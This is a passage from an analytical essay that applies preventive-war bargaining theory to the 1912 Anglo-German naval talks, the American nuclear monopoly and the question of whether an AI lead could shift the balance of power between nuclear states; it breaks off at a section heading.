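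The American and Israeli strikes of February 2026 came only eight months later. A raid that sets a programme back by months or years is worth much less than the permanent victory in Powell's model, so a government that relies on such raids may have to repeat them. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, and India considered attacking Pakistan's in the 1980s. The limited benefit of a raid may be one reason they decided against it.

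### Britain and the United States around 1900

A rival's growth alone is not enough to cause preventive war. The American economy overtook Britain's in the late nineteenth century, and American demands grew with it, but Britain repeatedly gave way instead of fighting. It accepted arbitration of Venezuela's border with British Guiana after an American ultimatum in 1895. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to share control of a Central American canal, and it later withdrew most of its forces from the region.

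British leaders could see that the United States was overtaking Britain. In 1902 the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, wrote that America was bound to forge ahead and that nothing could restore equality between the two countries. He thought Britain might have reduced American power by intervening in the American Civil War, but that a nation does not get such a chance twice.

Powell's version of the theory easily explains the peace of 1900. The shift in power was slow, and Britain had poor prospects in a war on the American continent, where Canada was almost impossible to defend. The rise of the German navy gave Britain another reason to avoid a quarrel across the Atlantic.

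Ideology is a rival explanation. Many people in Britain and the United States thought of themselves as one race with similar institutions, and in 1896 Arthur Balfour, a leading minister, said that war with the United States would have the unnatural horror of a civil war. Such feelings would have made American dominance seem less threatening. They are hard to separate from strategy, because Britain had strong reasons to emphasise kinship with a country it could not risk fighting.

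The missed opportunity Salisbury regretted is the harder case for the theory. In 1862 British ministers discussed offering to mediate between North and South, and a permanent division of the United States would have removed a future rival. They held back. The South's prospects were uncertain, Canada was exposed, and much of the public would have resented a war that helped slaveholders. Britain's fear of American growth may also have been weaker then than Salisbury's 1902 letter suggests. He was writing forty years later, so the letter is poor evidence of what ministers expected at the time.

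### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build one. These conditions seem ideal for preventive war, since the rival was hostile, the shift in power would be abrupt and neither side would trust the other's promises. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the atomic weapons programme of any country that was not a firm ally. Washington instead proposed international control of atomic energy, which Moscow rejected, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

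The American atomic monopoly was a smaller military advantage than it appears. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948 and few aircraft able to deliver them, while the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of western Europe. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities would cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by itself bring surrender. If a war had destroyed 40 per cent of what was at stake, patient states would have had to fight only if the Soviet chance of winning rose by more than 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

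American officials also expected to have more time. In 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency put the most likely date of a Soviet bomb at mid-1953. A government that delays its attack until shortly before it expects its rival's power to jump will be too late if the jump comes early. On this reading the theory still holds, and a misjudgment explains much of why the United States did not attack.

That defence is less convincing for the years after 1949. The American arsenal grew to around a thousand weapons by 1953, while the Soviet Union had far fewer and little ability to strike the United States. Few expected this advantage to last. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has shown that preventive war had more support in Washington then than historians once believed, and Eisenhower wrote his letter to Dulles in this period. Yet President Truman publicly rejected the idea in 1950, and the air force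 suspended a general who had advocated it. NSC-68, the strategy paper prepared for Truman that spring, argued against preventive war on the grounds that an attack probably would not force the Soviet Union to surrender and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

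## Why did the Anglo-German naval talks of 1912 fail?

In February 1912 the British government sent its war minister, Richard Haldane, to Berlin to look for a way to end the naval race between the two countries. Germany was the rising naval power, and Britain wanted it to stop enlarging its fleet, or at least to build more slowly. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a future European war. The two governments exchanged drafts for about six weeks without reaching an agreement.

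The Haldane Mission is a case of failed bargaining over restraint rather than preventive war, since Britain did not attack Germany when the talks failed. It is still a useful test of the theory because both governments left written drafts of the promises they wanted and explained why they refused each other's terms.

### Tirpitz's plan and the danger zone

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Naval Office, built the German fleet by statute instead of asking the Reichstag, the German parliament, for ships each year. Sondhaus traces the plan's growth in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*. The first navy law, in 1898, provided for 19 battleships and their automatic replacement after 25 years. A second law doubled the number in 1900, and after amendments in 1906 and 1908 the plan covered 58 capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers). German yards would start four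 a year until 1911, two a year from 1912 to 1917, and then three a year as older ships came due for replacement. The Reichstag could not legally shrink this fleet by withholding money.

Tirpitz asked for his ships in stages because one huge request would have offended the Reichstag and provoked a crisis with Britain. He also insisted that Germany refuse to negotiate with Britain until the fleet was complete. Naval strategists of the time thought that a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent's had an even chance of winning. Until Germany reached that ratio, it would be in a "danger zone", when Britain could destroy the German fleet before it was strong enough to fight back. After that, Tirpitz relied on what he called the "risk" theory. As *Anglo-german Relations Prior to the Great War*, a thesis on the Haldane Mission, explains it, even the world's strongest navy would then suffer so much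 damage in attacking Germany that an attack would be irrational.

In the model's terms, Tirpitz was planning a rise in power and thought a declining rival might attack before it was complete. In 1912, some Germans still thought Britain might "Copenhagen" their fleet, as it had seized neutral Denmark's navy in 1807. Tirpitz therefore stayed vague about his final goals and would not bargain over the ships, the source of Germany's future power, because they were supposed to make Germany safe from such an attack.

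Britain was slow to react to Germany's naval buildup. In *England and the German Fleet*, Tirpitz (1920) recalled that the British at first doubted that Germany had the money, technology or experience to build a first-class navy. Sondhaus dates British alarm to 1906, when the German navy became the second largest in the world.

Several attempts at a settlement had already failed. In December 1908 Bethmann's predecessor, Bernhard von Bülow, proposed starting three ships a year instead of four and building the postponed ones later, but Tirpitz rejected this as a "humiliation". In 1909 Bethmann offered to build more slowly in return for a promise of neutrality, and Britain declined. *How Britain Strove for Peace*, a wartime statement of the British case, describes what followed. In August 1910 Britain dropped its demand for a smaller programme and offered to settle for a promise not to enlarge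 the existing one. The Kaiser told the British ambassador that he would never agree to that, and in May 1911 Germany also withdrew its offer to build more slowly, saying that its shipyards needed steady orders.

### The approach through Ballin and Cassel

In the summer of 1911 Germany sent a warship to the Moroccan port of Agadir to pressure France, and Britain publicly took the French side. The crisis ended peacefully but left Britain and Germany nervous. Two businessmen then helped start new talks. Albert Ballin, who ran a Hamburg shipping line, was a friend of the Kaiser, and Ernest Cassel was a German-born financier with access to British ministers.

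Röhl's *Doomed to failure* (2014) credits Ballin and Cassel with the initiative. Haldane's memoir *Before the War* (1920) traces it to an informal message from the Kaiser, though Haldane says he knew nothing about it at the time. British ministers were certainly involved early on. Winston Churchill, who headed the Admiralty, and David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, consulted the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, and asked Cassel to go to Berlin.

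The confusion mattered because the Kaiser believed that the British had approached him. According to Röhl, he took their interest as proof that fear of his fleet had changed their minds, so he had a reason to keep building ships.

On 29 January Cassel delivered a short British memorandum. In it, ministers asked Germany to accept British superiority at sea and not to enlarge its naval programme, but to reduce it if possible. In return, Britain would not obstruct German colonial expansion, and each country would promise not to join in aggressive plans against the other. Bethmann hoped for more, and had told the Kaiser on 10 January that an agreement would bring Germany a great colonial empire and "drive a wedge into the Triple Entente", the loose grouping of Britain, France and Russia.

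Cassel came back with a friendly letter and a summary of a new German navy bill, the Novelle, which would enlarge the programme again. Tirpitz had planned such a bill for years because he never intended to let the building rate fall to two ships a year in 1912. On 3 February British ministers replied through Cassel that they would negotiate if Germany was open to discussing naval spending, for instance by changing the "tempo" of construction.

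### Haldane in Berlin

Haldane met Bethmann at the British embassy on 8 February, with instructions to explore an agreement but no authority to conclude one. By his own account, he told the chancellor that Britain had no secret military treaties but that Germany should not count on British neutrality if it attacked France. He said that a German army in the Channel ports would threaten Britain directly, and that Britain had a treaty obligation to help Belgium. He also said that if Germany built more ships, Britain would lay down two keels for each German one. Bethmann answered that his admirals and generals were difficult, and Haldane said he had the same trouble at home.

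The next day Haldane spent almost three hours with the Kaiser and Tirpitz. He argued that the world would laugh at a treaty of friendship if both countries then built more warships. Tirpitz wanted Britain to accept some limit on its own building and objected to the two-power standard, the British policy of keeping a navy as strong as the next two combined. They could not agree on a ratio, so they decided to leave ships out of the treaty. Once the treaty was agreed, the Kaiser would announce that it had changed his view of the bill, and Germany would delay the building and spread it over a longer period. Tirpitz was willing to drop one of the three extra battleships.

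This arrangement made the naval concession depend on a political agreement that the two sides had not yet reached. On 10 February Bethmann proposed a four-article draft. The two countries would declare their wish for peace, and neither would join a combination directed against the other. If either became "entangled in a war", the other would observe "at least" a benevolent neutrality and try to keep the conflict local. This duty of neutrality would not apply where it conflicted with existing agreements.

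The last article looked even-handed but favoured Germany, which had a formal alliance with Austria-Hungary, while Britain had only an understanding with France. Germany could have gone on supporting its ally, but Britain would have had to leave France to fight alone. Haldane told Bethmann that Britain could not accept the draft, because it would prevent Britain from helping France even if Germany attacked to take Dunkirk, Calais and Boulogne. The two men redrafted it as a promise not to make or join in unprovoked attacks, but Bethmann did not commit himself to the new version.

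### The Novelle

The Kaiser had given Haldane a confidential copy of the Novelle, but Haldane put it in his pocket unread because it was so long and complicated. When the Admiralty studied it in London, it found much larger increases than it had expected. Langhorne (1971), in *The Naval Question in Anglo-German Relations, 1912–1914*, describes the reaction there as genuine shock.

Churchill had already planned Britain's response to the extra battleships. He wanted Britain to have 60 per cent more dreadnoughts (the most modern capital ships) than Germany had under its existing law, plus two for every ship Germany added. The table shows what this meant for new construction over six years.

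| | New German capital ships | New British capital ships | British ships per German ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing German law | 12 | 21 | 1.75 |
| Novelle as drafted | 15 | 27 | 1.80 |
| Novelle with one ship dropped | 14 | 25 | 1.79 |

Germany would gain nothing from the Novelle's new ships as long as Britain kept to this rule. The Admiralty worried more about how many ships would be ready to fight at any moment. German battleships spent the winter training recruits, which gave Britain some relief for half the year. The Novelle created a third squadron with full crews, so Britain would face an active German fleet of 25 battleships and 12 battle cruisers all year, instead of 17 and 4. It also added 15,000 men and, by the Admiralty's estimate, 50 to 60 submarines.

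Britain had only 22 fully crewed battleships in home waters. Churchill thought it would need 40 available within a day to face 25 German ones, because Germany could choose when to attack and Britain would have to respond with whatever ships were ready. The Novelle thus increased the advantage of striking first much more than it changed the number of ships.

Churchill was nevertheless prepared to accept the bill if Germany carried it out over twelve years instead of six, and to slow British building in response. Germany conceded only a small part of this. On 9 March Churchill pointed out to his colleagues that the talks had started from the idea that the German programme would not grow, and that it was now certain to grow in each of the next six years.

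### The neutrality formulas

With little progress on the naval side, the two governments turned to the wording of the political agreement. Grey negotiated in London with the German ambassador, Count Metternich.

| Proposal | Key words | What Britain could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Bethmann's draft, 10 February | "benevolent neutrality" if the other is "entangled in a war" | Very little to help France |
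| Grey's first formula, 14 March | "no unprovoked attack upon Germany" | Defend France against a German attack |
| Metternich's addition | "benevolent neutrality should war be forced upon Germany" | Help France only in a war that nobody had forced on Germany |
| Grey's final formula | "neither make, nor join in, any unprovoked attack" | Defend France, but not join it in an attack |

Under the final formula, which The Spectator (1915) gives in full, Britain would also have declared that none of its treaties or understandings involved aggression against Germany, and that it would never join one with that purpose. Haldane and another minister, Lewis Harcourt, urged Grey to use the word "neutrality", but he refused because he thought it would suggest that Britain had promised more than the text said.

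On 18 March Bethmann telegraphed Metternich that the formula the cabinet had just approved was "worthless to our purpose". Langhorne considers it a very real concession and the closest Britain would come to neutrality. The German government thought the formula added nothing. According to the Colonist's *Britain and Germany* (1915), a newspaper summary of a semi-official German account, Berlin held that civilised states already owed each other such assurances.

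Historians disagree about how much Germany was asking for. Langhorne thinks it would accept only unconditional neutrality, so the search for a formula was unreal. The thesis on the mission calls this a common mistake, because Bethmann gave up his first demand and accepted a pledge that depended on who the aggressor was. The texts support the thesis on this point. The German account includes a version limited to wars in which Germany could not be called the aggressor, and *Pre-War Negotiations*, a press report from September 1915, quotes almost the same words from a British Foreign Office statement. The Foreign Office placed this version in Bethmann's talks with Haldane, but the German account placed it after Grey's first formula.

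The condition would have helped only if both governments could have agreed on who had started a war. According to an account published by the International Churchill Society (2015), the difficulty was what a "forced" war meant and who would decide. In the wartime British statement's example, Austria-Hungary quarrels with Russia, Germany supports its ally, and France then has to support Russia. Germany could claim, as it did in 1914, that others had forced the war on it, even if it had encouraged the quarrel.

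No court could have settled a dispute over whether Germany was the aggressor. If Britain decided for itself, the pledge gave Germany little more than Grey's formula did. If the German view prevailed, Britain would have had to stay out of the kind of war it feared. The two sides could therefore come close in wording and still find each other's proposals useless or dangerous.

It was also unclear what Britain would get for a pledge of neutrality. On 12 March Metternich indicated that Germany could withdraw the naval bill in return for a suitable neutrality formula, but British ministers came to believe that Germany would at most modify the bill. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, told Grey that Germany wanted a promise Britain could not give and made no "firm or solid offer" in exchange.

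### The naval holiday

On the day of Bethmann's telegram, Churchill announced his building standard in the House of Commons and proposed a "naval holiday". He expected Germany to start three capital ships in 1913 and Britain to start five in reply. If Germany started none, Britain would start none. Germany would save more than £6 million, and by not building three ships, he said, it would keep Britain from building five, more than it could hope to sink in a battle.

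The Kaiser replied through Cassel that he regretted that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. By June the Novelle, Germany's naval expansion bill, was law. Even without a treaty, Germany still dropped one of its three extra ships, and Britain cut two from its planned response. Britain could check Germany's cut by counting ships.

Churchill repeated his proposal in 1913 and failed again. Jagow, the German foreign secretary, complained that it would stir up the newspapers just as the naval question was losing public attention. In November 1913 the British naval attaché in Berlin reported that another attempt would be unwise. The navy law, he explained, had convinced Germans that they needed a fleet of a definite size by a definite date, and going back on it was "practically a constitutional impossibility". He thought a further offer would only strengthen the supporters of a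 bigger navy. Churchill and Grey were still exchanging memoranda on the subject in May 1914.

In February 1913 Tirpitz indicated that he could accept Churchill's ratio of 16 British capital ships to 10 German ones, which would have given Germany 62.5 per cent of British strength, slightly less than the two-thirds he had originally wanted. But Churchill meant the ratio to apply only to the German programme as it stood before the Novelle, and British ministers suspected that Tirpitz wanted to use the offer to separate Britain from France.

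### Could either side have believed the other?

Battleships are hard to hide, but Bethmann had told the Reichstag in March 1911 that checking compliance with a limit was impracticable. He said nobody would weaken his defences without "absolute certainty" that his neighbour was not secretly exceeding the limit.

A scare in 1909 shows how well Britain could monitor German building. British officials suspected Tirpitz of starting ships ahead of schedule, and Grey warned Metternich that Germany might have as many as 21 capital ships by 1912. Sondhaus found that German yards had collected materials early for two ships but started only one of them early, by a month. British intelligence was therefore poor at judging small changes in pace. But it erred on the side of alarm, and Germany would have had to hide a large secret programme from officials who were already inclined to suspect one. The two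 governments had also negotiated for months about exchanging information on their shipyards. By the British account, Britain accepted the main German conditions in January 1912 and never received an answer.

The more serious weakness of a German promise lay in the navy laws. Tirpitz had used them to prevent the Reichstag from cutting the programme, which made German growth highly credible. But the laws did not prevent the Reichstag from adding ships, as it had done in 1900, 1906 and 1908 before the Novelle, so they did nothing to make German restraint credible.

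Pressure for more ships returned almost at once. *Britannia Victorious?* (Seligmann, 2024) prints a report by the British attaché on the Navy League, a patriotic association with official encouragement. At its meeting on 9 June 1912, attended by officials from Tirpitz's own department, the League was already looking beyond the Novelle to about 5,000 more men and five more armoured cruisers by 1917. This suggests that a limit would have come under attack in Germany within months. But the attaché later reported that Tirpitz was losing influence because Britain had shown it would keep its lead. The Reichstag passed no further navy law before the war. A limit might still have lasted a few years, because Germany had little to gain by breaking it.

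The British promise that Germany wanted would have been much harder to keep. It concerned a war that might begin at any time and over any issue. If Germany had started to win, Britain would have had strong reasons to break its word, because a victorious Germany would hold the Channel coast and could turn all its resources against the Royal Navy. Grey told Metternich that Britain might stand aside, see France crushed and then have to fight alone. A German government that understood this had reason to doubt even a signed pledge, and would have been giving up ships for a promise it could not rely on.

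### Did the commitment problem cause the failure?

British ministers feared that Bethmann's draft neutrality pledge would bind them. A court able to enforce it would have given Britain even more reason to refuse, so the lack of an enforcer does not explain why the pledge failed. The Kaiser had rejected the principle of a binding limit on his fleet in 1910, and the record does not suggest that he wanted one in 1912 but doubted that Britain would do its part.

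Röhl has good grounds for calling the mission doomed. He thinks the talks revealed the fundamental reasons for Anglo-German antagonism. Bethmann expected an agreement to secure German pre-eminence on the continent, while Britain wanted to prevent any one country from dominating it. On this reading, no wording could have satisfied both governments, and whether the agreement could be enforced hardly mattered.

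The commitment problem does, however, help explain why Britain was so determined to keep its freedom to fight. Britain had no plan to attack Germany and could have lived with a prosperous German neighbour. But ministers worried that if Germany defeated France, it would become far stronger, and any earlier assurance to Britain would then depend on German goodwill. Promising neutrality would have strengthened Germany, much as ceding territory would, and no German promise about later conduct could have compensated for that. The theory therefore explains much of why the two countries' aims were incompatible, even if it does not directly explain why the talks broke down.

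Talks on other subjects went better. Britain and Germany continued to negotiate about Portugal's African colonies and the railway that Germany was building to Baghdad, and had almost completed an agreement when the war began. The thesis on the mission sees economic rivalry as the root of the quarrel, but these were economic and colonial questions, and the two governments came close to settling them. They were also questions on which a concession hardly changed the odds in a war between them, which is where the theory expects bargaining to succeed. (It helped that some of the territory belonged to Portugal.)

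The failure of the naval holiday needs a different explanation, because a deal there would have benefited both countries. If Britain was certain to build five ships in reply to Germany's three, both could build none, save the money and leave the balance roughly as it was. But Germany had to be convinced that Britain would pay for the five. Sondhaus reports that Tirpitz had always expected the expense of the race to force Britain to come to terms. In February 1912 Churchill wrote privately that the German navy "lived and fattened" on uncertainty about whether Britain would give up. This is a problem of private information, not of commitment. Churchill tried to solve it by announcing his standard in public, which would make it embarrassing for his government to retreat. Over the next two years this seems to have worked better than any of the formulas.

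### Divided governments and the tie to France

Haldane came home worried about who was in charge in Berlin. He liked Bethmann and thought him sincere, but reported that Tirpitz might replace him as chancellor and that nobody controlled foreign policy consistently. He quotes a foreign diplomat who found "not only confusion but chaos" at the top of the German state. There had been a warning in 1910, when the Kaiser ruled out a limit on the navy while his chancellor was still discussing one.

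During the talks, Metternich reported that Britain might bring battleships home from the Mediterranean, and the Kaiser telegraphed that Germany would treat this as a cause for war and mobilise. Bethmann offered to resign, and the Kaiser backed down. A British minister thinking of offering concessions in return for a promise from Bethmann had to consider how long Bethmann could keep it. In fact, Bethmann remained chancellor until 1917, and Tirpitz never got the post.

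Germany's internal divisions explain the failure to agree on naval limits better than the failure to agree on neutrality. A chancellor with full control of the navy might well have offered to withdraw the Novelle. But Bethmann wanted British neutrality more than anyone else in Berlin did, so presumably he would still have asked for it in return and Britain would still have refused.

The British government was divided too, though less dangerously. Some ministers wanted to offer more than Grey did, and senior Foreign Office officials wanted to offer nothing. Langhorne quotes a letter of July 1912 in which Arthur Nicolson, the head of the office, wrote that he was putting all his efforts into preventing any understanding with Germany. Officials like Nicolson feared that even a vague formula would make France and Russia suspicious. During his visit to Berlin, Haldane took care to tell the French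 ambassador there that he was seeking to reduce tension and that Britain would stay loyal to France.

Loyalty to France was therefore a real obstacle, but it is hard to separate from Britain's own security. Haldane's first objection to Bethmann's draft concerned the Channel ports, which would have mattered just as much if Britain had had no friends in Europe. The historian Niall Ferguson puts more of the blame on British inflexibility and argues that Britain could be stubborn because it was so strong at sea. That is true of the naval bargain, since Britain was winning the race and had little reason to concede much to end it. It explains less about the refusal of neutrality, which concerned the balance of power on land, where Britain was weak.

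### Why Britain did not attack

The same naval strength also explains why the danger zone passed without a British attack. Unlike the declining state in Powell's model, Britain could offset its rival's rise without a war, by building more ships. According to Haldane, annual naval estimates rose by more than £20 million, to £51 million, under Churchill and his predecessor. But a war would have cost much more, and would probably have brought the German army into France. As long as Parliament kept paying for ships, Germany's chance of winning at sea would not rise nearly enough to make war certain in the model.

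In 1912 Britain also withdrew its battleships from the Mediterranean to strengthen its home fleet, and France concentrated its own heavy ships in the Mediterranean. Each government insisted that it remained free to decide whether to fight. In August Churchill warned Asquith and Grey that the French would still be able to say they had left their northern coast undefended because of arrangements with the British navy. He wrote that Britain had "the obligations of an alliance without its advantages". Bethmann had hoped to separate Britain from France, but six months after the talks the German fleet had given them a new reason to depend on each other.

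## Would a lead in AI shift power far enough and fast enough?

Britain could answer Germany's naval programme by building more ships. Some writers expect a lead in artificial intelligence to shift power much further, and too quickly for a rival to respond.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, the policy researchers Patell and Guest (2026) use "powerful AI" to mean systems that outperform people at most or all mental work, which others call artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. A country that acquired such systems well before the rest might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to get its way against all rivals and keep that position. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible.

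In the model, the country with the AI lead is the rising state. The earlier calculations mostly assumed that a war would be equally destructive whenever it came. That assumption doesn't suit AI, because the boldest claim for it is that its owner could win a war without suffering much damage. Let d₀ be the fraction of the prize that a war today would destroy, and d₁ the fraction that a war after the shift would destroy. The declining state is then sure to fight if

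(1 − p)(1 − d₀)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ/(1 − δ) × [1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d₁)].

The left side is what the declining state expects from fighting now, and the right side is the best credible offer. Suppose p is still 0.3 and δ still 0.95, but both states have nuclear weapons and a war today would destroy 60 per cent of what they are fighting over. The declining state then expects 0.7 × 0.4 × 20 = 5.6 from fighting now.

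| After the shift | Leader's chance of winning | Damage from a war (d₁) | Declining state's best result from peace | Is war certain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader has much better conventional forces | 0.9 | 60% | 13.16 | No |
| Leader is sure to win but still faces full retaliation | 1 | 60% | 12.4 | No |
| Leader can halve the damage | 1 | 30% | 6.7 | No |
| Leader can prevent almost all the damage | 1 | 5% | 1.95 | Yes |

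Even if the leader's chance of winning rises by 0.7, war is not certain while the rival can still retaliate in full. War becomes certain only when the leader can bring the damage from a later war below about 24 per cent. For nuclear states, then, AI's effect on retaliation matters more than its effect on the battlefield.

The table assumes that the leader offers the best terms it credibly can. If the leader could dictate terms, the declining state would expect less than 5.6 from peace in all four cases and would fight.

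### The case for a large shift

Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), lists four powers that advocates of AGI have claimed for it:

- military and cyber weapons against which other states cannot protect themselves
- defences that make a country invulnerable, particularly to a large nuclear attack
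- explosive economic growth
- tools for manipulating a rival's political system.

Better weapons would increase Δ, and better defences would reduce d₁. Growth would help pay for both. Successful manipulation might give the leader what it wanted without a war.

The argument that one country could gain these powers before others caught up usually depends on AI that speeds up AI research. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its AI takes over most of the research, and its progress then becomes three times as fast. When the rival reaches the same point six months later, the leader has made another 18 months' worth of progress at the old rate, so the gap in capability has tripled. But if the rival's research then speeds up by the same amount, the gap stops growing unless the leader's pace keeps increasing.

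Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought examines this last condition in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026). He asks whether AI that improves AI would keep accelerating progress without more computing power. Better AI supplies more research labour, but researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and a shortage of it could limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. He thinks recent evidence makes continued acceleration more likely, but says it "could still go either way".

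### How fast is AI improving?

Much of that evidence comes from an assessment of the AI company Anthropic by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

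The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions sharply in response. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think AI will probably become so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather use it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

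The group's record gives some reason for caution. Its members described a similarly rapid takeoff in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable targets was only about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. But by November they thought the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario, mainly because of METR's estimate.

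That estimate may give AI too much of the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

Under this formula, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by about 46 per cent, while doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress. After Tadepalli allows for the extra computing power that Anthropic probably gave its researchers, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. A country would then need a lead in computing power as well as in AI systems to pull far ahead.

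OpenAI has also published evidence of faster progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast.

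This may be a delayed improvement rather than a new trend. The commentator gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. It ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), even though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Two broader indices of capability do not show the recent break in trend, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

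AI is clearly improving fast, and the pace has probably increased. Powell doubted that economic growth could move the military balance far in a single period, but his doubt is less reassuring when a technology may change this much in a year or two. Measures of AI progress, however, do not show how quickly better AI would change a country's chance of winning a war. Mueller, writing in 2025, expected AGI no earlier than the 2030s and thought that major economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to integrate it. His date now looks late, but his estimate of how long integration would take does not depend on when AGI arrives.

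### From wrestling matches to auctions

Fearon himself doubts that AI will greatly shift the balance between nuclear powers, and explains why in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A state that can do this is dangerous to invade, even for an invader with very good drones.

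North Korea is Fearon's main example. Its economy is tiny and its population is 7 per cent of America's. Without a strong ally, it would once have been almost helpless against a determined great power, but its nuclear weapons now make it fairly safe from invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but it has not been able to make North Korea stop developing its own. Fearon thinks this would not change even if AI made the American economy several times larger.

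He compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the larger, stronger or more skilful side can throw its opponent even if it cares less about winning. An intense conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few nuclear weapons, and the side losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. The outcome therefore depends at least as much on each side's resolve as on its strength.

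In the model, this affects who sets the terms. If conflict is like a wrestling match, a state that is certain to lose has to accept whatever the winner leaves it. If it is more like an auction, the weaker state can refuse terms that threaten its survival, because it cares more about surviving than the other side cares about conquering it. Fearon's argument therefore supports the table's assumption that the leader could not dictate terms, at least where the rival's survival is at stake.

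### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Fearon argues that AI could undo all this only if it made possible either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. He considers both unlikely.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at almost the same time. Suppose the rival has 300 nuclear weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 5 per cent chance of destroying all of them. With a 99.9 per cent chance for each weapon, that rises to 74 per cent, which still leaves about a one-in-four chance that at least one weapon survives and could destroy a city.

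In reality the chances would not be independent, since one faulty assumption about how submarines behave could leave a whole fleet intact. Fearon doubts that anyone, even with AGI, could estimate the odds reliably, because such a strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation against the real target. The defender can also make the problem harder by adding decoys and moving forces at random. Fearon points out that even a very intelligent computer cannot predict a general's private coin toss, because it lacks the necessary information. He draws on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors would be computationally intractable.

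A cyberattack might disable a rival's command system instead, but the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. Defenders can disconnect the most important systems from outside networks and combine encryption with printed tables of random codes. (If both sides keep the tables secret and use each code only once, no amount of computing power can break a message enciphered this way.)

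Missile defence has to cope with weapons designed to evade it. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel part of the way in orbit can change course unpredictably, and an attacker can add cheap decoys. An attacker that feared interference with its signals could program the missiles before launch and cut off all contact with them, though Fearon admits this would be dangerous.

Even perfect missile defence would not stop bombs that arrive by other means. A state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes, or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia's concern about American missile defence seems to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Russia could put them in Lake Baikal and the United States could put them in Lake Superior,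 where no enemy could hunt them.

These countermeasures, such as hiding nuclear bombs in rivals' cities, would themselves be dangerous, and Fearon acknowledges that an arms race to restore the ability to retaliate would bring new risks. He claims only that a threatened state would have ways to keep that ability.

### Survival and lesser stakes

If Fearon is right, Δ may be small when the survival of a nuclear state is at stake but much larger in disputes over things that neither side would risk nuclear war to keep. He accepts that AI could help a state take or defend what he calls marginal territory. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and AI could bring similar advantages in targeting and cyberattacks. He guesses that once several states had the technology, it would favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground under more accurate fire.

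The inefficiency condition could hold over such limited stakes. Two states might, for instance, dispute a border province. If a local war would destroy only a fifth of the province's value, and AI would raise one side's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.7, the original example would apply unchanged and the other side would fight now.

Attacking the leader's AI programme to protect the province would make much less sense. If such an attack carried a 1 per cent risk of a nuclear war that would be a hundred times as bad for the attacker as losing the province, the expected loss from that risk alone would equal the loss of the province.

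Fearon lists Taiwan among the issues that states might care about enough to risk nuclear war, but he also suggests that AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces in the region at the start of an attack. A large shift in the local military balance might therefore matter a great deal, even if neither China nor the United States could disarm the other.

### What Fearon assumes about AI

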